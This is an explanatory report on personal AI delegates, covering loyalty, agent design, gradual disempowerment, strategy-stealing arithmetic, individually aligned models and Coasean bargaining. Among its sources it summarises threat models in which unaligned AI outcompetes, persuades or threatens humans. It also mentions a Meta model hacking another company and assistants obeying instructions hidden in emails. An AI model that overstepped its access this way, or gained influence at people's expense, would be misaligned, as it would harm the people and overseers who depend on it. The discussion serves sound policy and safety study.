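# Personal AI delegates as a way for individual people to keep power

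## What a personal AI delegate is and what it is meant to prevent

A personal AI delegate is an AI agent that advises, negotiates or acts for one person or institution, known in law and economics as its principal. Some researchers, and the head of at least one large technology company, want everyone to have a delegate so that ordinary people keep a say in a world where AI systems do most of the thinking and work.

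Suppose a tenant's lease runs out in two months and her landlord wants to raise the rent from £1,300 to £1,450 a month. The landlord's delegate sends the new terms to hers. Her delegate looks up what similar flats nearby cost, finds that two in the same building stood empty all winter, and offers £1,350 for a two-year lease. The landlord's delegate counters with £1,400 and a clause that makes the tenant pay for boiler repairs. After a few dozen messages, exchanged in seconds, the delegates settle on £1,380 for two years, with the landlord responsible for the boiler. The tenant reads a half-page summary, then signs or refuses.

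In this version the delegate bargained and the tenant decided. If it had only told her what other flats cost and drafted a reply, it would have been advising. If she had authorised it beforehand to accept any rent under £1,400, it would have been acting, and she would have learned of her new lease after the fact. A person can catch bad advice before it does harm, but has to undo a bad action afterwards. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of delegation. At L0 the agent automates fragments of a task and the person makes every decision. At L1 it runs longer stretches of work while the person still steers the important choices. At L2 it makes routine decisions itself and the person steps in at a few checkpoints. At L3 it handles a whole domain while the person audits afterwards, settles disputes and changes the policy. The same agent can work at different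 levels in different domains, so the tenant might leave her electricity contract at L3 and keep her lease at L1. Wu and colleagues stipulate that the person can revise the goals and withdraw the agent's authority at every level.

### What "loyal" can mean

From here on, a "loyal" delegate means one that tries to advance its principal's aims within the law and does not secretly serve its maker or anyone else. That excludes a delegate that steers the tenant towards landlords who pay its maker a commission. This definition leaves open what her aims are, so "loyal" can still mean quite different things.

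A delegate's loyalty can mean obeying its user's instructions, serving her present wishes, or serving her considered interests. Suppose a tenant tells the delegate negotiating her rent to accept "nothing above £1,350", although she would gladly pay £1,380 for two years without another rise. A delegate that obeys instructions turns down that offer. A delegate that serves her present wishes, meaning whatever she would agree to if asked now, accepts it. A delegate that serves her considered interests does what she would want after thinking the matter through with the relevant facts. If she has applied for a job in another city, for example, on reflection she would pay extra for a clause that lets her leave early, though this evening she only wants to finish the negotiation.

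Obedience is the easiest of these to check, since anyone can compare what the delegate did with what it was told to do, but no one's instructions foresee every offer. A delegate that serves the tenant's present wishes has to guess what they are, and on a bad day it gives her whatever she would have accepted on impulse. One that serves her considered interests has the most freedom both to help her and to overrule her. If it refuses a deal she wants because it judges the deal bad for her, she will have trouble telling whether it is still working on her behalf.

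Wu and colleagues use more than one of these meanings. They want an agent to make decisions as the user would, which seems to mean following her present wishes, including her habits and lapses. But if a purchase would push her investments past a risk limit she set earlier, they want the agent to pause and ask her, "even if the original instruction was to buy". The earlier limit lets the agent delay the new order to check with her, but not refuse it outright. This rule is sensible when there is time to ask.

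### The parts of an agent, and who controls them

A personal agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on enormous amounts of text and then trained further to carry out tasks. Before acting, the model reads instructions from the company that makes the agent and from the user. A memory holds notes about the user and earlier tasks, and software adds the relevant ones to the model's input. Tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service turn the model's output into actions. Permissions determine which tools the agent may use and when it needs the user's approval. These parts work in a loop. The software gathers information about the situation, the model proposes a step, and the permission rules allow it, block it or refer it to the user. A tool then carries out any approved step, and the result goes back to the model.

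Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026, are a commercial example. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, they use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, and each runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in a data centre. They have a browser and plugins for more than 4,000 apps, and they sign in to websites with saved passwords that the model never sees. When a dot has no task, it does research in the background, but it cannot send messages or change anything in an app while doing so. With Meta's agent, Muse, a separate agent called Sentinel must approve any action before Muse can reach the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Works 24/7 to get things done’*. Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse but is kept apart from it. Users also choose what Muse may do, such as whether it may only read their email or send it too.

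The user sets her own instructions and most of the permissions, and the maker controls nearly everything else. The maker trains the model, which shapes the choices it tends to make. The maker also writes the standing instructions, and can replace either the model or the instructions with an update. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so a single company does all of this and also runs the machine. A technically minded tenant could instead take an openly published model, fine-tune it (train it further to suit her) and run it on her own computer.

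Whoever hosts the agent, permissions protect the user against only some failures. A permission rule can stop an agent from sending an email, but the tenant cannot use it to tell whether the model ranked three insurers in her interest or in somebody else's.

### Gradual disempowerment

A delegate that negotiates rent saves its principal some time and perhaps some money. The larger hopes for delegates respond to a worry that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, in their view, is that these systems have always needed people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe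 and repeat them. The effect of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the economy, people would lose power by losing wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People earn money because their work is useful, and their spending influences what gets produced. If AI does the work for less money, income no longer goes mainly to workers, households have less to spend, and production shifts towards what people with money want. Strikes also lose their force. Competition speeds this up because firms that keep people checking each decision fall behind firms that don't. Firms and individuals also invest less in skills that machines will soon have, so workers are replaced sooner.

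On the same reasoning, governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources and have less need to listen to their citizens. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. Human police and soldiers can also refuse orders, and human officials can bend rules. Automating their jobs removes that check, and good enough surveillance can stop a protest before it starts.

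The argument about culture is the most speculative. Beliefs that badly harmed the communities that held them used to die out with those communities, which limited the damage. AI systems that write, select and pass on cultural material could weaken that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an example that they concede did little harm. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted an erratic persona called Sydney. Users' posts about it ended up in later training data, and unrelated models now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

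Problems in one system also spread to the others, and a fix can move a problem instead of solving it. For example, if wages disappear and the state pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs them.

This could happen even if no AI wants power. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how it might unfold. A financial firm adopts AI traders that beat human ones, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. They see this as success, so their competitors follow. Later, a board overrules its AI's advice and the share price falls, or officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them. Throughout, the AI systems do what people ask. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, but nobody chooses the combined result. Kulveit and colleagues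 therefore think that making every AI system obey its owner would not be enough to prevent this. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide little. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

This argument rests on mechanisms and uses history as illustration. Kulveit and colleagues list measurements that could detect a loss of influence, but they do not show that one is under way, and the labour share they cite held steady through a century of new machines. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all mental work. Most of the case depends on that claim. Rentier states support the part about taxes, but even those states have needed people to staff their ministries and armies, so they are weak evidence of what would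 happen if that need disappeared altogether. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are, and notes the objection that advanced AI might help people avoid them.

Among many other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the competition that is pushing people out. They do not claim that this would be enough.

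### The personal agents on sale in late 2026

Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) says the agent can also haggle on its user's behalf. Meta's own examples include getting more for a used car and lowering a bill, so the tenant's case is not far off, at least on her side of the negotiation. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reported that OpenAI presented dots on 29 September for work such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems. The Indian Express also names SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, Microsoft's Autopilot and an agent called Instinct among the competitors.

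The makers mostly promise convenience under the user's control. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta assures users that they stay in control of their Muse and decide how much access it gets. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, and it keeps a record of what it has done. It can complete tasks without asking if Meta considers them low-risk, and Meta concedes that it "can and will still make mistakes", according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* describes a mistake reported by Meta's own staff, in which Muse delivered a message full of random bank balances. Most of the faults that staff reported apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed. When Muse reached Britain in November 2026, the data protection regulator announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme, and the competition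 authority had already obtained changes to make the terms and conditions fairer.

Meta promises less about loyalty. It says it will not pass details of conversations to its advertising systems, but Engadget adds that a user's shopping could "indirectly" influence the ads she sees. Bell (2026) reported in October, in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps.

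Wu and colleagues place the current products between L1 and L2, and they propose a score for further progress, the Agentic Oversight Index:

AOI = U − λP, where U = tanh((V − C) / s)

V is the value of the result to the user, C is the cost of running the agent, and s is a scale for the kind of task. The tanh function maps the net value to the range between −1 and 1. P is the burden of supervision, and λ is its weight. If two agents have the same net value, the one whose user supervises less always scores higher, which suits someone with a lot of email to handle. Wu and colleagues also want people to keep control of consequential decisions, but the formula has no separate term for that control, and it gives a higher score when people are less involved, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

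Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025) that AI systems better than people at thinking were "now in sight" and that Meta would bring one to everyone, to direct towards whatever they value in their own lives. He contrasted this with others in the industry who, he said, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), an essay he published in August 2026 said the biggest risk is that one government or entity gains too much power over AI. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) pointed out that the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Spreading AI widely addresses the fear that a few people will hold all of it. It is a weaker answer to gradual disempowerment, which could happen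 even if everyone had a capable agent, as long as firms and ministries still gained by doing without people. The 2025 statement does not explain how someone with a personal superintelligence would go on earning a living.

### The positions

Supporters give different reasons why personal AI delegates could help people keep power. Some argue that people with loyal delegates as good as their rivals' could copy whatever methods the rivals use to gain influence, and so keep their present share of it. Others argue that delegates could strike deals and take part in public decisions, including votes, that take too much of people's time today. Still others insist that the person must control the delegate, because one controlled by a platform company will end up serving the company. Critics respond that people could lose power even with perfectly loyal delegates. The two sides disagree about whether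 a stronger delegate gets its person a better deal at the expense of someone with a weaker one, whether a delegate can know what its person wants and will act on it, and whether people who hand over their decisions stay in charge of them or become dependent.

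## The case that loyal delegates would let people keep their share of power

Supporters of this case start from the power people have now. Many own homes, pensions or shares, most adults in democracies can vote, and companies and governments still have to take some notice of them. If people could use this power as skilfully as any corporation or ministry, they might keep it even after machines had taken over most of the work.

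Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sketched this argument in a few sentences in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). He said he had given himself about an hour and a half to write the post and had put much less effort into it than usual. He also said that he worries more about AI systems with goals of their own than about gradual disempowerment, and that he was suggesting what would help most if one did worry about it.

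Greenblatt imagines that every human has "a competitive and aligned AI representative". In this report's terms, that is a loyal delegate about as capable as anyone else's AI. It advises its principal and acts for her under her direction. He thinks that giving everyone such a delegate before they lose much power would deal with most of the problem.

In his account, such a delegate would invest its principal's money as well as other actors invest theirs, so that she would not fall behind for lack of skill. It would also watch the institutions in which she has a stake, and warn her if a company's managers were slipping out of their shareholders' control or a democracy was about to stop answering to its voters. At present few small shareholders read a company's filings, because their time is worth more to them than anything their shares could gain. A delegate could read everything for very little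 money. The warning would have to come while her vote still counted, and many others would have to act on it with her.

The delegate would also tell its principal when she seemed to be making a mistake by her own standards, or when she might change her mind after more thought, but it would not overrule her. Greenblatt adds that anyone who did not want this advice could turn it off.

Two of his other suggestions support this one. He wants AI companies to release new models more often, which would narrow the gap between the AI people can use and the AI companies keep for themselves. He also wants the public to understand what is coming, so that people bargain while they still have leverage. He gives low priority to research on how a whole civilisation could stay on course, partly because delegates could do that research later, with money pooled from many people.

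All this relies on Greenblatt's passing claim that people with good delegates could "strategy steal effectively". An older argument explains why strategy stealing might be enough for people to keep their share of power.

### Copying the strategies of rivals

The phrase comes from game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. An extra mark of one's own is never a disadvantage in this game, so both players would be sure to win, which is impossible. The second player therefore cannot have such a strategy. The proof does not show which moves the first player should make. It requires only that each side can do whatever the other can.

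In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to influence over the future. He considered a contest between humans and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from theirs. He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, as they can with money but not with a machine that makes only one product.

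This rests on a symmetry argument that Christiano took from another researcher, Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Divide the humans into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, the AI has no advantage over any of them. Each of the hundred parties should then expect to end up with about 1% of the influence, so the humans together keep about 99%. They only have to do as well as the AI, though they would presumably need AI of their own to manage that.

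Christiano's post sets out what follows if people can copy their rivals' strategies, but it does not show that they can. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented at length on the post, observed that people used the same name for the claim that humans can copy AI strategies and for the project of making that claim true. Christiano replied that he had meant the claim as an assumption for the sake of argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the project.

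Christiano spends much of the post on ways the symmetry could break. The most obvious is that nobody may know how to align AI. An unaligned AI could then use its full abilities for its own ends, while people would have no equally able system they could trust. Humans also need food, air and a tolerable climate, so a conflict that software would survive could kill them. They can be talked out of their goals, perhaps more easily than an AI can. In bargaining, an AI that cares less about avoiding destruction can make threats or take gambles that people would not dare to match.

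Some of these problems also arise when the rivals are companies, governments and richer people, as in Greenblatt's version. An advertiser can persuade a customer more easily than the customer can persuade the advertiser. A tenant who needs a home next month cannot wait as long as a landlord with forty flats, even if their delegates negotiate equally well.

Another difficulty is that people may care less than their rivals about the distant future. Christiano responds by counting only the resources that each side devotes to the long term. Suppose people hold 60% of all wealth but set aside half of it to spend on themselves, while their rivals save everything. People's long-term savings are then 30% of all wealth and their rivals' are 40%, so people start with about 43% of the resources devoted to the future. If they invest as well as their rivals do, they keep that share. He thinks this would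 give unaligned AI a one-time advantage but leave the rest of the argument intact. Dai thought this answer too quick, because a one-time loss could still deprive people of much of what they value if they would, on reflection, wish they had saved more.

Dai's main objection was that a loyal AI that respects its user's wishes as they stand will also respect her mistakes, which a rival without that restraint can exploit. Dai added that some successful strategies may be too complicated for her to understand, so she would never think to ask for them. Christiano answered that he had in mind something closer to "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" than to a narrow order such as telling an AI to start a car company. He also said he was referring to the preferences a user would have on reflection, since she may be unable to tell for herself whether she is still in control.

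Obedience is not enough for this argument, because a principal cannot ask her delegate to copy a strategy she has never heard of. To keep up with an unrestrained rival, the delegate has to take a broad aim from her and work out the rest itself, guided by her considered interests. This makes it hard for her to check whether it is still loyal.

Christiano added during the discussion that people could also lose their share without being outcompeted. They might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time".

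### How a share changes over time

The argument is about shares, and small differences in growth have large effects on a share over time. Let s be the fraction of all wealth that people hold at the start. Their wealth grows at a rate g each year and their rivals' wealth grows at a rate h. After t years, people's share is

s(1+g)^t / [s(1+g)^t + (1−s)(1+h)^t]

The numerator is people's wealth after t years, and the denominator is total wealth. If g equals h, the growth terms cancel and people's share stays at s, however fast the economy grows. This is the simplest form of strategy-stealing. People who start with 60% of the wealth and earn 10% a year, while their rivals also earn 10%, still have 60% a century later.

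If the rates differ, the ratio of people's wealth to their rivals' changes by a factor of (1+g)/(1+h) each year. If people's wealth grows at 10% and their rivals' at 12%, that factor is about 0.982, so the ratio falls by a little under 2% a year. The table shows how this changes an initial share of 60%. The last column is for an economy that AI has made grow much faster, with the two rates in the same proportion.

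| Years | Both sides grow 10% | People 10%, rivals 12% | People 50%, rivals 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 60% | 56% | 44% |
| 20 | 60% | 51% | 29% |
| 50 | 60% | 38% | 6% |

People lose their majority after 23 years in the slower economy and after seven in the faster one. If AI speeds up growth, a small disadvantage that people could otherwise correct over a generation becomes urgent.

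People can lose their share without becoming poor. If their wealth grows 10% a year, it is about 117 times larger after 50 years, even as their share falls from 60% to 38%. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life might not mind. The smaller share matters more to anyone worried about influence, because rivals with a larger share can outbid them for political favours or for things in fixed supply, such as land.

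Spending has the same effect as a lower return. Suppose both sides earn 10% a year, but people spend 2% of their wealth each year while their rivals reinvest everything. People's wealth grows 8% a year, and after 20 years their share is again about 51%. Christiano's one-time loss depends on people being able to set aside a fixed part of their wealth for living costs and leave the rest to grow. If their spending rises in proportion to their wealth, the loss continues every year.

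The formula also doesn't depend on how people divide their share among themselves. If the richest tenth own most of the 60%, they will still own most of it under perfect strategy-stealing. For someone who starts with nothing, s is zero, so the share stays at zero at any rate of growth. Many people are close to that position. A tenant might have £5,000 in savings and a salary of £32,000. If her savings grow by 10% a year for 20 years, they come to about £34,000, roughly one year of her present salary. If she loses the salary, she will have spent the savings on rent long before then. Her most valuable asset is her ability to work, and the argument about investing assumes that AI has taken away most of its value.

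### AI aligned to one person

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine propose a delegate that would help this tenant keep earning. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), they expect companies to automate from the bottom up. An employer offered AI that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year first stops hiring juniors, then lays staff off. As the systems improve, the cuts reach managers and finally executives. The "curse," in their view, is that once states and companies no longer depend on people's work, they have little reason to invest in people, as Kulveit and colleagues also argue.

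Drago and Laine do not trust institutions alone to solve this, because the same loss of incentive would weaken the institutions. They want to make democracy more responsive, and to make society more resistant to AI-enabled catastrophes so that governments have less reason to centralise the technology. They also want to spread AI in a form that keeps people economically necessary, first through tools that make workers more productive and later through AI aligned to the individual user, in an economy where each agent belongs to one person and earns money for her. The state would tax her income, not the agent's activity. The law would forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards, so that the chain of ownership always ended with a human.

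Such an agent needs something to sell that a large company's AI does not already have. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge an economy runs on is spread among people who each know their own circumstances, and no single mind ever has all of it. *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this to AI, arguing that even a superintelligent corporation could miss the demand for a coffee shop that someone keeps hearing about from her neighbours. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to write it down, so it rarely gets into the text companies use to train models. To collect all of it, an AI planner would need cameras on every corner and microphones on every person.

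Drago and Laine therefore planned to train language models on one individual's knowledge and align them to that individual. For example, a shopkeeper might know that her street fills up after the Thursday market and that her regulars dislike one brand of bread. She could train a model on her records and correct it when it orders the wrong stock. The model would handle more and more of the ordering and pricing while she continued to correct it, and the profit would be hers. A chain store's system might have more computing power but would have less information about her street.

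*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a 2026 statement by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells customisable models, argues that a prompt is not enough to give a model its user's values. In the company's view, a prompt changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves its deeper habits in place, and a shared model that let prompts change its core behaviour would be easy to attack. The company concludes that users should be able to change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

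Gwern Branwen reaches a similar conclusion in *Guardian Angels* (2026), which proposes a model that learns to produce what its principal would produce, only better. Training it to serve a single known person should make it harder to trick. An assistant that serves everyone may follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an email, because it cannot easily tell who is entitled to give orders. Branwen thinks such a model would be trustworthy because it is by definition on its principal's side, but a developer would still have to show that a particular model fits the definition. He also says that such models cannot solve the larger problems of AI alignment and would be one layer of protection among several.

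### Greenblatt's doubt and Laine's reply

Greenblatt supports aligning AI to individual users, and when Drago asked whether his proposal differed from theirs, he said it did not. But he doubts that the user's own knowledge will be worth much. He agrees that people should be able to fine-tune models easily, but he does not expect this to give a local business any real advantage over a large one. If he is right, a large chain's AI system may be able to earn whatever a shopkeeper's loyal delegate could, and at lower cost.

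Greenblatt is also sceptical of trying to help people working with AI compete against AI working alone. He argues that companies already have huge incentives to build such tools, so a few more idealistic developers would add little. The tools might not even keep people useful for longer, because they also speed up AI research. Drago and Laine had cited Cursor, a program that helps people write code, as evidence that products which leave a human in charge can succeed. Greenblatt replied that he did not see Cursor as a good development for anyone with these worries.

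Laine replied in the comments on Greenblatt's post, asking what Greenblatt made of Hayek's point and saying that humans and AI still complemented each other surprisingly well in mental work. He also disputed how much of the future the market had already settled. He put the role of culture and accident in the race to build AI agents that replace workers closer to 50% than 5%, arguing that the beliefs of a few labs shaped the race and that different beliefs could have led elsewhere. He thinks individuals matter even more to progress in how people work with machines, and suggested that computer interfaces would be much worse today if Steve Jobs had never lived.

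Laine agreed that a fast takeoff, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, would leave less time for any of this to help, and less time for the public to understand what was happening and choose policies. But he thought it would also let people build up their position faster, since the same AI would multiply what they could achieve in their last year of useful work. Greenblatt, who had said he did not want to spend much time on the topic, did not answer the question about Hayek. Another commenter took his side, arguing that a human working with AI would almost always be worth much less than AI that replaced her, provided the replacement really worked.

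Hayek's argument supports Laine less than it first seems to. It explains why a distant planner lacks local knowledge, but it does not show that a human must hold that knowledge. A chain store can put sensors and an AI manager in each branch and let each manager decide for itself. This would decentralise the chain's decisions, much as Hayek recommended, without employing anyone. Thinking Machines concedes that AI can advance quickly without people in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and all the relevant information is available. Its case therefore depends on how much paid work is more like running a shop than playing chess, and on how long that lasts.

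The company's example from industry is just as ambiguous. In 2014 Toyota brought expert craftsmen back onto automated production lines, and the man in charge explained that people need knowledge and skill to "teach the machine". Toyota evidently still needed its craftsmen then. But a company may no longer need a craftsman once a machine has learned from him, and a delegate trained on the shopkeeper's judgment could make her unnecessary in the same way. Thinking Machines answers that local knowledge keeps changing, so the teaching never ends. If that is wrong, she would still own the delegate and its profits, but she would live on income from property rather than from work that others need her to do. Drago and Laine themselves warn that powerful institutions have little reason to look after people they do not need.

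How long people stay useful also depends on how quickly AI improves. Drago and Laine used measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. In early 2025 that length was doubling about every seven months. They expected that on this trend AI would need almost seven more years to reliably complete month-long software tasks, though they thought breakthroughs in algorithms would very likely shorten this. Software is, as they point out, easier to automate than much other work, so shopkeepers may stay useful for longer than programmers. They admit that keeping people useful is a temporary remedy, but hope it would give more people time to acquire a stake in the AI economy before their labour loses its value.

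### What the argument needs

For people to keep their share of power, their delegates must be about as skilful as their rivals' AI. AI companies can use their newest systems before the public gets them, which is why Greenblatt wants more frequent releases. People must also be able to afford good delegates. Drago and Laine describe a system that costs $20,000 a year and can do most of a highly skilled job. A company would gladly pay that to replace an employee, but few employees could afford it themselves. Drago and Laine expect competition from openly published models to push prices down. They also consider whether richer actors would buy something stronger, and say they know of no general reason to expect the returns to extra intelligence to grow or shrink.

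Equally skilled delegates would not guarantee people equal returns. If a delegate costs £240 a year, the tenant with £5,000 in savings would spend 4.8% of them on it, which cuts a 10% return roughly in half. For an investor with £100 million, the same fee would be negligible. Wealthy investors can also buy into private companies that are usually closed to small savers. Christiano's assumption compares groups of similar size, so it does not imply that one tenant can do what an investment fund can. To do that, she would have to pool her money with thousands of others, and their delegates would have to agree on how to use it.

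People would also need delegates early, because strategy-stealing preserves the share they have when they become able to do it and doesn't restore what they have already lost. If people earn 10% a year while their rivals earn 12%, and catch up after ten years, their share stays at 56%. If catching up takes twenty years, it stays at 51%. In the fast-growing economy, a ten-year delay would leave them with 44%. Greenblatt was unsure whether good AI advisers would exist before much of the disempowerment had happened.

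Finally, people need some power to start with. Those without savings may still have a vote, and Greenblatt's version of the argument includes political power as well as wealth. He thinks redistributing wealth and preserving democracy would be good, but that working on either is probably a less effective use of effort at present. Yet if someone has no property, her delegate has no money to invest and can help her keep power only if her vote continues to count or somebody gives her a share of the wealth.

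## The case for delegates that bargain and vote for people

A tenant with no money to invest may still have something other people want. A builder wants her to tolerate his noise, a delivery company wants to use her street, and a politician wants her vote. Today the builder and the delivery company rarely ask her, because asking would cost them more than her agreement is worth. The politician asks every few years. Delegates could make it cheap to ask her about almost anything.

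In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier argues that AI delegates would let people settle many conflicts by making deals, where governments now impose one rule on everybody. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay's title refers to the economist Ronald Coase.

### Coase and the cost of making a deal

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Coase discussed a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. Suppose the cattle destroy £100 of crops a year and a fence would cost £60 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he puts up the fence, because it costs less than the crops. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer puts it up for the same reason. The fence goes up in both cases, and the law only determines who pays for it. If the fence cost £150, neither would want it, and the cattle would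 go on eating the crops.

This works only if bargaining costs nothing, and Coase knew that it always costs something. People have to find the other parties, agree terms and make sure everyone keeps to them. These transaction costs are small between two neighbours, but between a factory and 10,000 households they can easily exceed the gains from a deal. Governments then impose a ban or a tax, or do nothing.

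Krier thinks delegates could cut these costs so much that a negotiation which takes $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. He also relies on Hayek's argument about local knowledge. A city council does not know that one resident can stand loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or that another would share a car if it added less than ten minutes to her journey. The residents' delegates would have this information and could pass it on when it mattered.

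### The delivery truck and the clean-air fee

In one of Krier's examples, a company wants to send a diesel delivery truck down a street where a child has asthma. He gives no figures, so suppose that 20 households live there and have the right to keep the truck out. Nineteen would let it through for 10p each, and the child's family wants £3. Each household's delegate already has its price from earlier conversations and sends it to the truck's delegate. The total is £4.90, and a detour would cost, say, £7 in fuel and the driver's time, so the truck's delegate accepts. The company puts the money in an escrow account, which releases it to the households once the truck has passed. The company is £2.10 better off than if the truck had taken the detour. If the detour cost only £2, the truck would take it.

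A ban would force the truck to make a £7 detour to avoid £4.90 of harm. Without any rule, it would drive through even when a £2 detour would spare the street. People could not easily do better by negotiating themselves. If each household spent ten minutes on the negotiation and valued its time at £12 an hour, the talking alone would cost £40. Delegates could also make exceptions that a ban would leave out. In Krier's example, a neighbour in labour needs the fastest way to hospital, and everyone's delegate drops its price to zero.

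If the truck had the right to pass, the residents would pay up to £4.90 to keep it away. That would cover the £2 detour but not the £7 one, so the truck would take the same route as before on both days, but the residents would pay money instead of receiving it. The result also depends on the family being able to afford £3. If it can't, the truck comes through and the fumes harm the child just as much.

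Krier expects delegates to form coalitions in the same way. If a factory applies to increase its emissions, the delegates of 10,000 residents could agree on a collective price within moments and present it as a single demand. He compares this to a union. Poor neighbourhoods would gain most, because companies can build something ugly or dirty there more easily than in rich neighbourhoods, where residents have lawyers.

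Easier bargaining can create new problems. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting easier, but also to cause congestion and make prices less transparent. They leave open whether people will gain overall, pending future evidence. A commenter on the essay at the Cosmos Institute's site gave the example of job applications, which used to show some interest in the job because they took effort to write. AI has made it trivial to send out hundreds of tailored CVs. Another commenter objected that much of this pricing is already possible and that people hate it. Delegates would help if people hate the haggling, but not if they object to the price itself.

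### What Krier leaves to the state

Somebody has to decide whether the residents start with a right to clean air or the truck with a right to pass. Krier calls this a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights that courts have established over centuries and let democratic politics change them. He concedes that the choice can affect what happens as well as who pays. A poor farmer may sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now, and people usually demand more to give up a right than they would pay to get it. Krier would also have the state subsidise delegates for people who cannot afford them.

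Courts would still enforce the deals, for example if the delivery company refused to pay the fee. The state would also forbid some actions, however much someone offered to pay. Krier admits that bargaining does little against someone who wants to release a pathogen, since that person does not want a deal. He leaves such catastrophic risks to the police and the law.

Krier also wants people to decide some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes, so that the rich cannot outbid everyone else. Yet he treats a developer's plan to put up an ugly building in a residential area as a sale in which the homeowners name their price. This matters to a tenant, whose vote would count as much as her landlord's. In a sale, the landlord would collect the money and she would have to put up with the building work, unless the law had given her something to sell. Krier does not explain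 who would choose between the two methods, though both sides would have a strong interest in the choice.

### Whether it pays to ask for more

When a developer needs every homeowner's consent to a sale, each homeowner can demand an absurd sum. Krier proposes a bargaining club whose software privately asks each homeowner for the least she would accept, then turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, everyone receives the same price. Krier claims that nobody gains by exaggerating, because a higher figure "just risks killing the deal" without increasing the payment.

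If the homeowners' own figures set the price, a homeowner can gain by overstating hers. Suppose three homeowners would accept as little as £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000, and the developer would pay up to £120,000 in total. Each receives the highest figure that anyone names. If they are all honest, they get £30,000 each and the developer pays £90,000. But if the third asks for £39,000, the developer still accepts, because the total is £117,000, and she makes an extra £9,000. Either of the others could do the same.

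Asking for more than £40,000 would end the deal, so a homeowner who doesn't know the developer's limit takes a risk by exaggerating. But the third homeowner would only break even if she honestly asked for £30,000, which is what the deal costs her. She therefore loses nothing if asking for slightly more drives the developer away, and she gains if the developer accepts.

Krier's claim would be right if the homeowners were competing. Suppose the developer needed only two of the three properties and paid both sellers whatever the losing bidder had asked. The first two homeowners would receive £30,000 each, and neither could raise that by asking for more. But when the developer needs everyone's consent, there is no losing bidder to set the price.

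The club could instead fix the price before anyone names a figure. At £35,000 each, the developer pays £105,000 in total. The homeowners only have to say yes or no, so they have no reason to lie. But the club has to guess the price. At £25,000 the third homeowner refuses, and at £45,000 the developer refuses, so either way they miss a deal that could have left everyone better off.

Another method pays each homeowner the most she could have asked for without ending the deal, given what the other two asked. Her own figure then affects whether the deal happens but not how much she receives, so she does best to be honest. The three would receive £70,000, £80,000 and £90,000, a total of £240,000. That is twice what the developer is willing to pay, so somebody else would have to supply the difference.

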